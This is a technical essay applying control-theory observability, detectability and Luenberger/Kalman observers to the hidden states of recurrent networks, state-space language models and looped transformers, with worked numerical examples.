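# Observability limits for latent state estimation in recurrent networks

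## Hidden states, input streams and three estimation problems

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest design, this vector is all the network keeps of the past. If the vector loses information from an earlier input, the network can recover it only if the same information arrives again. Since the 1960s, control theory has studied a closely related problem called state estimation, which is working out a machine's internal state from its sensor readings. Its central concept is observability. A system is observable when any two different states eventually produce different measurements.

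Two equations describe the network:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is the output. The function $f$ is the update and $g$ is the readout. Training sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside $f$ and $g$. After training, the weights stay fixed while $h_t$ changes from step to step. The sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is the input stream, and $h_0$ is the starting state.

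### A number and a bit

Take a small network on board a refrigerated truck. Every minute its input contains a thermometer reading $r_t$. At departure, and never again, the input also contains one bit for the destination: 0 for the northern depot, 1 for the southern. The hidden state has two entries. The first is a running estimate of the temperature,

$$a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}r_t,$$

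and the second, $b_t$, copies the destination bit when it arrives and afterwards repeats itself: $b_t = b_{t-1}$.

Suppose a fault adds 8 degrees to the first entry and flips the second, while an undamaged copy of the truck's network receives the same readings. Subtracting one network's update from the other's cancels the readings, so the gap between their temperature estimates obeys $e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}e_{t-1}$. It shrinks to 4, 2 and 1 degrees, and after ten minutes it is below a hundredth of a degree. The bit would stay wrong even after a year of thermometer readings, because the readings are the same whichever depot the truck is heading to. Unlike the temperature, the destination has no observable correlate, meaning no effect on later inputs.

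Both kinds of entry occur in working models. The layers of Mamba, a family of recurrent language-model architectures, use an update that Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write for the second version as

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t.$$

The network computes the factor $\alpha_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current input. A value of one half gives the truck's temperature estimate, and a value close to 1, with $\gamma_t$ close to 0, gives something like the destination bit. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both factors. A large step makes the network forget faster and give the current input more weight, while a small one leaves the old state almost unchanged. Because $\alpha_t$ never quite reaches 1, a stored value still decays over long stretches. At a constant $\alpha_t$ of 0.999, it loses half its size in about 693 steps.

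### Three questions under one word

People who ask whether a recurrent network's state is "observable" may have any of three problems in mind.

| Question | Unknown | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input history fix the hidden state? | $h_t$ | The input stream and the weights | The network preserves differences in its starting state |
| Can the hidden state track a latent variable of the world? | A quantity outside the network | The input stream | Two different situations produce the same inputs |
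| Can an outsider infer the hidden state? | $h_t$ | Whatever someone has recorded | Two different hidden states leave the same record |

A simple test for the first question is to start two copies of a network in different states, feed both the same inputs and watch the distance between them. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a gated recurrent unit, a standard recurrent network, trained on sensor data from a service robot. The copies converged over 20 trials, although the design did not guarantee this. A network whose copies always converge has the echo state property, meaning that the input history alone determines its hidden state. The truck's network passes the test for its temperature entry. For the destination entry, the result depends on when the history begins, because copies started before departure agree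 as soon as the bit arrives, while copies started a minute later may disagree for the whole journey.

The second question is primarily about the world and its sensors, and only then about the network. If two situations generate identical inputs, $f$ receives identical arguments, and a given network ends in the same hidden state either way. More training cannot enable the network to distinguish the two situations, and can at most lead it to a sensible guess.

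An outsider who wants to know the hidden state faces a different obstacle, because they see only the network's outputs. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) applies the control-theoretic definition of observability to recurrent networks: two different initial states must produce distinct outputs for some input sequence. How much an outsider can recover from measuring only a few units depends heavily on the network's update rule. In *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sun, Ching and Akutsu (2026) construct a network of four on-off units, with no external input, in which five successive readings of a single unit identify the starting state. For all but two of the network's sixteen states, each step shifts the units' values one place along a ring, so the measured unit takes on the other units' values in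 turn. Four readings are not enough, because the states 0110 and 1000 both produce 0, 1, 1, 0 and differ only at the fifth reading.

In another class of network, units hold arbitrary real numbers and apply the ReLU function, which replaces every negative value with zero. Sun and colleagues prove that an outsider must measure at least half of the units in these networks, however long the recording runs. This is because replacing different negative values with the same zero can erase a difference between two states, which then cannot show up later in another unit.

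The answer to one question implies little about the others. If a network's update returns zero for every input, its history determines its hidden state, and an outsider who knows the weights also knows that state, but the state tracks nothing. Conversely, if the readout of the truck's network prints only the temperature, the destination bit may be correct for the entire journey, but no one can tell from the printout what it is.

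### The world's outputs are the network's inputs

Newcomers who move between control theory and machine learning tend to stumble on the word "output". In control theory the outputs are what sensors measure on the system under study. For a recurrent network those same measurements are inputs. Written out, the world has a state $s_t$ that evolves by its own rule, and the sensors deliver some function of it:

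$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t), \qquad x_t = m(s_t).$$

A device that takes in such measurements and maintains a running estimate of $s_t$ is what control engineers call an observer. *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems* (2026) credits the classical version for linear systems to Luenberger in 1964, and its counterpart for noisy measurements to Kalman in 1960. Luenberger's observer corrects its estimate by a fixed multiple of the difference between the measurement that arrives and the one it predicted. The truck's temperature entry already has this form, as a rearrangement shows:

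$$a_t = a_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_t - a_{t-1}).$$

The new estimate is the old one plus half of the surprise. The destination entry has no such term because there is no measurement to compare it with.

So the recurrent network is an observer of the world, and a person who monitors the network is an observer of the network. "Observable" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whose state and which measurements. The notation also varies confusingly. Andrieu and colleagues use $x$ for the state of the world, $h$ for the sensor function and $z$ for the hidden state, while Sun and colleagues use $x$ for the state of the network.

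Andrieu and colleagues also show how the first two questions are related. Under a condition that makes the network forget its starting state, the hidden state converges to a function $T$ of the world's state. This answers the first question but not the second, because $T$ might send two different states of the world to the same vector. They prove that $T$ sends different states to different vectors when the current measurement and its first $\ell$ rates of change determine the world's state. The proof also requires the hidden state to have at least $p(\ell+1)$ numbers for $p$ measured quantities, and the network's dynamics to be fast enough and meet a mild technical condition. A decoder can then recover the world's state from the hidden state.

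One of their test systems is an oscillator with position $q$ and an unknown constant $c$:

$$\ddot q = -q + (c - q^2 - \dot q^2)\,\dot q.$$

The network receives only $q$ and has to estimate $c$. Once the oscillator settles, it swings with amplitude $\sqrt{c}$, so $c$ can be estimated from any cycle. Position, speed and acceleration together determine $c$ except at the turning points, where the speed is zero and the next derivative is needed. Hence $\ell = 3$, and by the theorem the hidden state needs at least four numbers. No input gives $c$ directly, but a network that loses its estimate can form a new one, unlike in the truck problem, where the input gives the destination directly but the network cannot recover it once lost.

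The service robot has a similar split. Its wheel and inertial sensors measure its motion but not its position on a map, so software adds up the movements to estimate position. Any error that enters this total stays in every later position. The recurrent network corrected the motion readings before they were added, and its training target came from a laser-based localisation system that would be absent in deployment. The network improved the position estimates considerably by reducing the error entering the total, but the method does not remove error that is already there.

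### Recurrence over time, over depth and through text

In the classic case $t$ counts items in a sequence. Older networks of this kind pass the whole hidden state through a nonlinear function at each step. Most of their successors in language modelling use an affine recurrence: for a given input, the update multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a term. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, write it as

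$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t).$$

Architectures differ mainly in the matrix $A$. Mamba-2 shrinks everything in one unit of the layer by the same factor. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, two forms of linear attention, can also erase what the state stores along one chosen direction without changing the rest, which makes room for a new entry. Models from Qwen use Gated DeltaNet, and models from Kimi and Z.ai use Kimi Delta Attention.

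Large models rarely rely on such layers alone. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), developers combine them with a few layers of ordinary attention, which keep an entry for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), or with attention over a sliding window. Ordinary attention can look up the truck's bit at any later point. With a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, the size used in that paper's experiments, no attention layer can directly look up a bit that appeared 10,000 tokens ago, so the model depends on whatever its layers have carried forward.

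Recurrence over depth happens before the model emits a token. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so the index in $h_t$ counts passes instead of words. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times, so each token passes through eight layers. *Looped World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2019. Large commercial models have since adopted it. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026). OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses the technique too (Mint, *Caution*).

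The form of the input stream in such a loop depends on the model's design. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models with input re-injection, which feed the original input into every pass, from models without it. The looped model Ouro doesn't use re-injection. Its first pass starts from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, and later passes don't receive them again. In the truck example, the input is like the thermometer with re-injection and like the destination bit without it.

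The third form of recurrence runs through written text. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes how, in chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate tokens that return to its context and shape later predictions. The state that persists is the transcript, which anyone with access to it can read. This channel is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden vector contains thousands of numbers. Some methods remove this bottleneck. Coconut, which *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) names as an early instance, feeds the hidden state back directly as the next input. With either method, part of the input stream is the model's own earlier output rather than measurements of the world. Rereading a wrong intermediate result may reveal an inconsistency, but it provides no new evidence about the world.

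One model can combine these forms, and then they interact. Digisensus, a company in Vilnius, encountered this when it looped some layers of Qwen3.8-27B without retraining. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* explains that 48 of the model's 64 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running memory. Three passes through such a layer advance its memory three times for a single token, so the company's engineers had to save the memory before the loop and restore it before each extra pass.

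### Replay

Replay recomputes the hidden state from the weights, the starting state, the inputs and any random draws, and in principle it is exact. The update gives $h_1$ from $h_0$ and $x_1$, then $h_2$ from $h_1$ and $x_2$, and so on to any step. Random draws are included because a language model usually picks each token by a weighted draw, and some of the looped models that Blayney and colleagues study begin from a random latent state.

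Exact reproduction takes some care in practice. Digisensus ran one configuration twice on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. It scored the answer letter that the model rated highest, so there was no random sampling, but 233 answers (about one in fifty) still changed between runs. Digisensus does not trace the cause, but rounding is a likely one. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and the resulting rounding differences can change the answer when two options are rated almost equally. Exact reproduction therefore also depends on the order of the arithmetic, which few people record.

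Replay recovers a hidden state unless required information is missing, something has disturbed the state, or the computation is too large. The truck's network cannot replay its own past because it has not stored the inputs. An outside monitor may have the full transcript but lack the weights, or have both but lack the random draws. If a fault flips the destination bit mid-journey, replaying the original inputs gives the state the network would have had without the fault, not its actual state. Even a monitor with the transcript, weights and random draws must repeat much of the model's computation for each transcript it checks.

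Replay also doesn't show whether the hidden state is right. If the truck's input never included the destination, an engineer could compute the network's hidden state exactly and still not know which depot to call.

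## What measurements can and cannot correct: the linear case

For worlds whose rule and sensors are both linear, control theory settles exactly which errors the measurements can repair. The model is

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t, \qquad x_t = C s_t.$$

The world's state $s_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers. The matrix $A$ moves it forward one step, and $C$ turns it into sensor measurements. A known outside influence, such as a thermostat setting, would only add a known amount to each measurement. An observer can subtract that amount, so the equations omit such influences.

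### Observable, reconstructible, detectable

If the world starts in $s_0$, the measurements are $Cs_0$, $CAs_0$, $CA^2s_0$ and so on. Stacking the first $n$ of these matrices gives the observability matrix:

$$O_n = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two starting states produce the same measurements exactly when $O_n$ sends their difference to zero. The system is observable if this never happens for two different states, which is the case when $O_n$ has rank $n$, meaning $n$ independent rows. Noise-free measurements after the first $n$ add no information about the starting state. Taha (2017) explains in *Observability and State Estimator Design of Dynamical LTI Systems* that $A^n$ is always a combination of the lower powers of $A$, so each later measurement is a combination of earlier ones.

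Rudolf Kalman introduced observability in 1960. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines it for linear functions of the state rather than for states themselves. Such a function is observable if one can compute its exact value from a finite run of measurements. This definition suits the truck example, where the temperature is observable and the destination is not.

The unobservable quantity can be a combination of entries in $s_t$ instead of a single entry. A course example from LTH (2017), the engineering faculty of Lund University, has two water tanks whose levels decay at the same rate, and a sensor that measures only the difference between them. The observability matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. The tanks' average level cannot be determined from the sensor, since adding the same amount to both tanks does not change any reading.

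Observability also depends on the timing of measurements. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the example of an oscillating particle whose position is measured at regular intervals. If the interval is exactly half the period, each reading is minus the previous one whatever the particle's speed, so the readings never reveal the speed. At any shorter interval, two readings determine it. The result of the rank test therefore changes from unobservable to observable, although little changes in practice. At 99 per cent of the half-period, the speed changes the next reading by only about 3 per cent of the amplitude it contributes to the oscillation, so estimating it with a noisy sensor would take many readings.

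A network usually needs the current state of the world, not the starting state. A system is reconstructible if a long enough run of measurements determines the current state. This is slightly easier to satisfy than observability, because the dynamics may erase a difference between states before anyone measures it. Take $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ and $C = (1, 0)$. The second component of the state is never measured and becomes zero after one step, so its starting value can't be recovered, but anyone who knows $A$ knows that it is now zero. Dahleh and colleagues show that, in general, $A^n$ must send to zero every state that $O_n$ sends to zero. If $A$ is invertible, it erases nothing, so the two properties are equivalent.

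Detectability is a weaker condition still. A system is detectable if every difference in state that the measurements cannot reveal decays to zero by itself, however slowly. The water tanks are detectable because the common level decays. Every observable system is reconstructible, and every reconstructible system is detectable.

A second test uses eigenvectors to identify differences between states that the readings cannot reveal. An eigenvector $v$ of $A$ is a direction that $A$ only rescales, so $Av = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. Control engineers call the motion along such a direction a mode. If $Cv = 0$ as well, a world that starts in $v$ produces the readings $CA^tv = \lambda^t Cv = 0$ at every step $t$, just like a world that starts in zero. Conversely, every unobservable system has at least one eigenvector with $Cv = 0$, possibly with complex entries. The system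 is detectable if $|\lambda| < 1$ for every such eigenvector.

### The observer's error

Luenberger's observer runs a copy of the world's rule and corrects it with each measurement:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = A\hat s_t + L\,(x_t - C\hat s_t).$$

The estimate $\hat s_t$ plays the part of the hidden state. The bracket contains the surprise, and the matrix $L$, the gain, sets how far it moves each entry of the estimate. Write $e_t = s_t - \hat s_t$ for the error. Subtracting the observer's update from the world's gives

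$$e_{t+1} = A s_t - A\hat s_t - L\,(C s_t - C\hat s_t) = (A - LC)\,e_t.$$

The error evolves independently of the world's state. With $L = 0$, the observer simulates the world without using measurements, and the error obeys $e_{t+1} = Ae_t$, so it shrinks only if the world's own dynamics shrink it.

This observer copies the system's dynamics and adds a correction based on the measured error. Kalman's 1960 paper already contained a special case, in which he chose the gain that recovers the exact state after the fewest measurements, at most $n$.

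Now suppose that $v$ is an eigenvector that the sensors miss, so that $Av = \lambda v$ and $Cv = 0$. For every gain $L$,

$$(A - LC)\,v = Av - L\,(Cv) = \lambda v - 0 = \lambda v.$$

An error along $v$ is therefore multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step, as it would be without measurements. This remains true if the gain changes from step to step, because the same calculation holds for each $L$. It also remains true if the observer applies its correction after the new measurement arrives, as in the truck's temperature entry. The error matrix is then $(I - LC)A$, which also sends $v$ to $\lambda v$.

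*An Introduction to Observers* (Luenberger, 1971) shows that a designer can choose the dynamics of the estimation error freely if and only if the system is observable. In their chapter on observers, Dahleh and colleagues add that if the system is unobservable, the unobservable modes, and only these, remain in the error for every observer gain $L$.

A trained network need not contain a copy of $A$, so one might hope that some other design escapes the limit. Luenberger's paper covers this as well, with the result that almost any linear system can serve as an observer. In discrete time it concerns a network with the update $h_{t+1} = Fh_t + Gx_t$, where $F$ and $A$ have no eigenvalue in common. A unique matrix $T$ then solves $TA - FT = GC$, and

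$$h_t - T s_t = F^t\,(h_0 - T s_0).$$

If all eigenvalues of $F$ are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the hidden state converges to $Ts_t$, where $T$ is an earlier, linear version of the function $T$ in the theorem of Andrieu and colleagues. Applying the equation for $T$ to the missed direction $v$ gives $\lambda Tv - FTv = 0$, so either $Tv = 0$ or $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $F$. The assumption rules out the latter. Therefore $Tv = 0$, and the hidden state converges to a value that does not depend on the component of $s_t$ along $v$.

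The network can carry information about $v$ only if $F$ has the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The truck's network carries this information with $\lambda = 1$ by copying the destination bit, but then $F^t$ does not shrink an error in the copy either.

The same limit applies to nonlinear devices. Worlds that start in $s_0$ and $s_0 + v$ produce identical measurements, so any device started in the same way makes the same estimate in both. The true states differ by $\lambda^t v$, so in at least one world the estimate is wrong by at least half the size of that difference.

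### Three worlds with one sensor

In the following examples the state has two entries, and the sensor reads only the first, so $C = (1, 0)$. Each observer starts with an error of 8 in both entries.

In the first world nothing changes, so $A$ is the identity matrix. With the gain $L = (0.5, 0)$,

$$A - LC = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This reproduces the truck, with the temperature in the first entry and the destination in the second. The second world has $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.9)$ and the same gain, so the unseen entry loses a tenth of its value at each step. In the third, the unseen entry is the speed at which the seen one moves:

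$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A - LC = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the errors in the seen and the unseen entry.

| Step | Constant unseen entry | Fading unseen entry | Unseen speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |
| 1 | (4, 8) | (4, 7.2) | (8, 6) |
| 2 | (2, 8) | (2, 6.48) | (6, 4) |
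| 3 | (1, 8) | (1, 5.83) | (4, 2.5) |
| 10 | (0.008, 8) | (0.008, 2.79) | (0.086, 0.047) |

When the unseen entry is constant, its error stays at 8 forever. A different gain, $L = (0.5, 0.5)$, reduces the unseen error from some starting points and increases it from others. Starting from $(8, 8)$, the errors become $(4, 4)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. Starting from $(8, -8)$, they become $(4, -12)$, $(2, -14)$ and $(1, -15)$, and the unseen error approaches $-16$. An error of $(0, 8)$ does not change, as the proof requires. The gain helps only if the designer knows in advance, from a source other than the measurements, that faults tend to push both entries in the same direction.

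The second world is detectable because of its fading entry. The error in that entry halves about every 6.6 steps, and no gain can speed this up. Kia explains why the error fades by splitting the unseen part into a contribution from the unknown starting value, which dies away, and a contribution from quantities that the observer knows or can compute. An observer can therefore begin with any guess, but it must update that guess by the right rule. If a network kept its guess constant while the true value faded to zero, its final error would be as large as the guess.

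The sensor doesn't read the speed in the third world either, but the system is observable because the difference between two successive readings is the speed. The matrix $O_2$ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The error in position stays at 8 after the first step, because the measurement removes the old error but the observer's wrong speed adds a new error of 8. The surprise of 8 reduces the error in speed by a quarter of 8, to 6. Both errors then shrink toward zero, roughly halving at each step in the long run.

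This repair depends on the second entry of the gain. With $L = (1, 0)$, the observer would correct its position but never its speed, and the errors would stay at (8, 8) indefinitely. Observability guarantees that a suitable gain exists, but a badly designed or badly trained observer may still fail to use the evidence. The gain $L = (2, 1)$, by contrast, removes any error within two steps. When the sensor is noisy, such large gains add more noise to the estimate, because $L$ multiplies the noise along with the surprise.

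### Unseen variables with and without effects

The sensor measures neither the destination nor the speed directly, but the speed affects a quantity that it does measure, while the destination affects nothing. A variable without its own sensor can therefore still have an observable correlate. Dahleh and colleagues give another example, a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, where the sensor measures only the cart's position. In their simulation of the linearised system, the observer starts with the pendulum's angle wrong by 0.2 radians, and its estimates of the angle and both speeds converge to the true values. This is possible because a leaning pendulum changes how the cart moves, so its angle eventually affects the cart's position.

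The influence has to run from the unseen variable to the measurements. Chen, in *Controllable and Observable Subspaces Kalman Canonical Decomposition*, gives an example that reverses the arrow:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = (1, 0).$$

Here the seen entry drives the unseen one, which is a running total of everything the sensor has read. Both rows of $O_2$ are (1, 0), so the total is unobservable even though each reading is added to it. An observer that starts with the right total can keep it up to date, but the measurements can never reveal an error in the starting total. The service robot's position estimate, a sum of measured movements, has this structure.

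Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, turned this into a general definition. A system is unobservable if some choice of coordinates separates out a group of variables that affects neither the remaining variables nor the measurements. In those coordinates, with $o_t$ for the observable part and $u_t$ for the unobservable part, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} o_{t+1} \\ u_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_o & 0 \\ A_{21} & A_u \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} o_t \\ u_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_t = C_o\, o_t.$$

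The zero in the upper right corner means that $u_t$ does not affect $o_t$, and $u_t$ is also absent from the measurement. The block $A_{21}$ can be arbitrarily large, as in Chen's running total. The eigenvalues of $A_u$ are the ones that no gain can shift, and the system is detectable if they are all smaller than 1 in absolute value.

The full Kalman decomposition also separates variables by whether outside inputs can move them, which divides the state into four parts. When a system starts at rest, its response depends only on the part that inputs can move and measurements can reveal. Kalman illustrates this with a circuit whose coil and capacitor have values chosen to balance each other. If the circuit starts at rest, its current follows the applied voltage exactly as in a plain resistor. The voltage changes the magnetic flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor by equal amounts,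 but their effects on the current cancel, so measuring only voltage and current would not reveal that the circuit stores anything.

### Random disturbances

The discussion so far has assumed that the state follows its update rule exactly. In the same 1960 paper, Kalman also studied a version in which a random disturbance, now usually called process noise, enters the state at every step. Uncertainty about an unobservable variable that does not decay then grows steadily, even for an observer that started with the right value.

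To see this, let the unobservable part be a single number,

$$u_{t+1} = \lambda u_t + A_{21}o_t + w_t,$$

where the disturbance $w_t$ has mean zero and variance $q$ and is independent of everything else. Suppose someone even gives the observer the exact value of $o_t$ at every step. The observer can then account for the term $A_{21}o_t$, but it has no evidence about $w_t$. The variance $P_t$ of its best estimate's error obeys

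$$P_{t+1} = \lambda^2 P_t + q.$$

For $\lambda = 1$ the solution is $P_t = P_0 + tq$, which grows without bound. For $|\lambda| > 1$ it grows exponentially. For $|\lambda| < 1$ the variance settles at $q/(1-\lambda^2)$, because old disturbances fade as new ones arrive.

With $q = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the typical error (the square root of the variance) settles at about 0.23. With $\lambda = 1$, it reaches 10 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing. By the same arithmetic, a robot that adds an independent error of 1 centimetre to its position at each step will typically be off by a metre after 10,000 steps.

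Even a poor sensor on the variable changes this. Suppose the observer measures a value with $\lambda = 1$ and $q = 0.01$ through noise of variance 1, a hundred times the variance of each disturbance. The variance of the best prediction then satisfies $P^2 = q(P + 1)$ and settles at about 0.105, a typical error of 0.32. The Kalman filter achieves this by choosing the gain that minimises the error variance. Dahleh and colleagues explain that this gain should be smaller when the sensor is noisier and larger when there is more process noise, because the state keeps moving away from the old estimate. Bayesian filtering extends the analysis from a single best estimate to a whole probability distribution.

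### From matrices to trained networks

The negative result carries over to nonlinear worlds and networks without change, but the positive results mostly survive only for small errors.

Take two copies of a trained network that receive the same inputs, one of them slightly disturbed. The gap $d_t$ between their hidden states approximately obeys

$$d_t \approx J_t\, d_{t-1}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

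The matrix $J_t$ is the Jacobian. Its entries describe how a small change in each number of the old hidden state changes each number of the new one. For the truck's network, $J_t = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 1)$.

The Jacobian $J_t$ corresponds to $A - LC$ and not to $A$, since a trained network does not keep its model of the world and its use of the measurements in separate matrices. If $J_t$ preserves some error, the inputs may contain no evidence about the variable, as with the destination, or the network may have failed to learn an available correction, as with the speed observer with gain $(1, 0)$. In both cases $A - LC$ has an eigenvalue of 1, so an engineer has to examine the world and its sensors as well as the network to tell them apart.

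For a single layer with an affine recurrence, such as Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, the equation for the gap between two copies' states is exact for errors of any size, as long as both copies receive the same inputs. Subtracting one copy's update from the other's cancels the added term and leaves $A(x_t)$ times the old gap. In a stack of layers, this holds only for the lowest disturbed layer, because the layers above it receive different inputs in the two copies.

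Even then the matrix changes with the input, so the eigenvalues at a single step can mislead. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, and repeating either one eventually shrinks every error. Alternating them multiplies some errors by about 4.5 every two steps. What matters is the product of the Jacobians along the whole sequence.

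The linear test can mislead when the sensor is nonlinear. Suppose a sensor delivers $x = s^2$ for a constant $s$. Its slope at $s = 3$ is not zero, so a small error there changes the reading. But the sensor gives the same reading for 3 and $-3$, so an observer that has settled on the wrong sign will have no prediction error. If instead $x = s^3$, the slope at zero is zero, and the linear test classifies the direction as invisible even though different values of $s$ always give different readings.

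Large errors may also behave differently from small ones inside the network. A network may store the destination near one of two attractors, states to which its own dynamics return it after a small disturbance. It then corrects small errors in the stored bit without help from the inputs, but a complete flip persists.

Finally, the error equation assumes that the observer knows $A$. If it uses a slightly different matrix $\hat A$, the equation becomes

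$$e_{t+1} = (\hat A - LC)\,e_t + (A - \hat A)\,s_t,$$

and the world's state feeds new error into the estimate at every step. Dahleh and colleagues note that small mismatches do not destabilise a controller built on such an observer, but that the situation can be much worse if the model has the wrong number of state variables. They also tried their pendulum observer, whose gain they had computed from the linearised equations, together with its controller on the full nonlinear pendulum. Starting from 0.2 radians, the angle stayed within about 0.6 radians for the ten seconds of the simulation.

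Estimating the unknown constants as well can reduce mismatch. Course slides from Linköping University treat a constant $\theta$ as an extra state with the rule $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$. The constant $c$ of the oscillator described earlier is such a state. Its eigenvalue is 1, so an error in it never fades by itself, but measurements can correct it because $c$ affects the amplitude. According to the slides, the method has many pitfalls. One difficulty is that an unknown constant usually multiplies other states, which makes the observer's problem nonlinear even when the world is linear.

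## When the input history alone fixes the hidden state

The error of Luenberger's observer shrinks because an engineer chose a suitable gain. Nobody chooses a gain for a trained recurrent network, so whether differences in its hidden state die out depends on its weights and inputs. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, introduced the term "echo state property" for the case in which they do. A network has this property if every infinite input history $\dots, x_{t-1}, x_t$ allows only one current hidden state. Any two sequences of hidden states that obey $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x_k)$ at every step of the same infinite past must then end in the same $h_t$, so $h_t$ is a function of the inputs alone.

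Jaeger wanted this property for a training method that needs little computation because it leaves the recurrent weights at random values and fits only the readout. In one demonstration, a network of 100 units received a slow sine wave and was trained to output half its seventh power. Jaeger ran it for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 to let the effect of the starting state fade, and fitted the output weights to the rest by linear regression. The mean squared error in a later test was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. If the hidden state had still depended on where the network started, the fitted weights might have been useless after a restart.

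### The contraction condition

The simplest guarantee is that every update brings any two hidden states closer together. Suppose there is a number $c < 1$ such that, for all states $h$ and $h'$ and every input $x$,

$$\lVert f(h,x) - f(h',x)\rVert \le c\,\lVert h - h'\rVert.$$

Start two copies of the network at a distance $d_0$ and feed them the same inputs. After one step they are at most $c\,d_0$ apart, after two steps at most $c^2 d_0$, and after $t$ steps

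$$d_t \le c^t d_0.$$

The echo state property follows if the hidden states stay within a bounded region. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two states in that region. Two state sequences with the same infinite input history were at most $D$ apart $k$ steps ago, so they are now at most $c^k D$ apart. This bound holds for every $k$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the two current states must be equal.

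In a standard network with the update $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}x_t)$, the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the largest singular value of $W$ (the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector) can serve as $c$ if it is below 1. Jaeger also proved that the property fails if $W$ has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value and the inputs may be zero.

This leaves a gap, because a matrix can stretch some vectors even though all its eigenvalues are small. In Jaeger's experiments, every network with all eigenvalues below 1 had echo states, and many engineers adopted this as a rule. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* later gave counterexamples. A small one is

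$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.25 \\ 10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues have an absolute value of about 0.71. With zero input, the network has fixed points at $(0, 0)$ and at about $(0.92, 1.00)$, and it stays at whichever one it starts from. Near zero, the second unit grows with the first and limits the first unit's growth. But tanh caps the second unit at 1, which is too little to counter the first unit's weight of 2 on itself.

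Designers can also build contraction into a network. Andrieu and colleagues do this in continuous time by imposing a condition on the Jacobian, and they construct a gated recurrent unit that satisfies it.

### One cell with two weights

A single unit is enough to show convergence and its failure:

$$h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

When $w = 0.5$, the contraction condition holds with $c = 0.5$. Two copies that start 1 apart are at most $0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098$ apart after ten steps, whatever inputs they share.

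With $w = 2$ and zero input, the cell has two stable resting points, the solutions $\pm 0.9575$ of $h = \tanh(2h)$. A copy that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles near 0.96, while a copy that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.96. A copy at exactly zero stays there, but any small disturbance pushes it to one side. Someone who knows the weight and the entire input history, an infinite sequence of zeros, cannot tell which side the cell is on.

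Now let both copies receive a single pulse $x = 3$, followed by zeros again.

| Step | Input | First copy | Second copy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.958 | −0.958 | 1.915 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.795 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.001 |

The pulse makes both copies positive, and they then converge to the same resting point. A pulse of 1 would be too small, because the second copy would rise only to −0.72 and then fall back. The pulse must exceed 1.915, the value that exactly cancels $2 \times (-0.9575)$.

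### The inputs matter as well as the network

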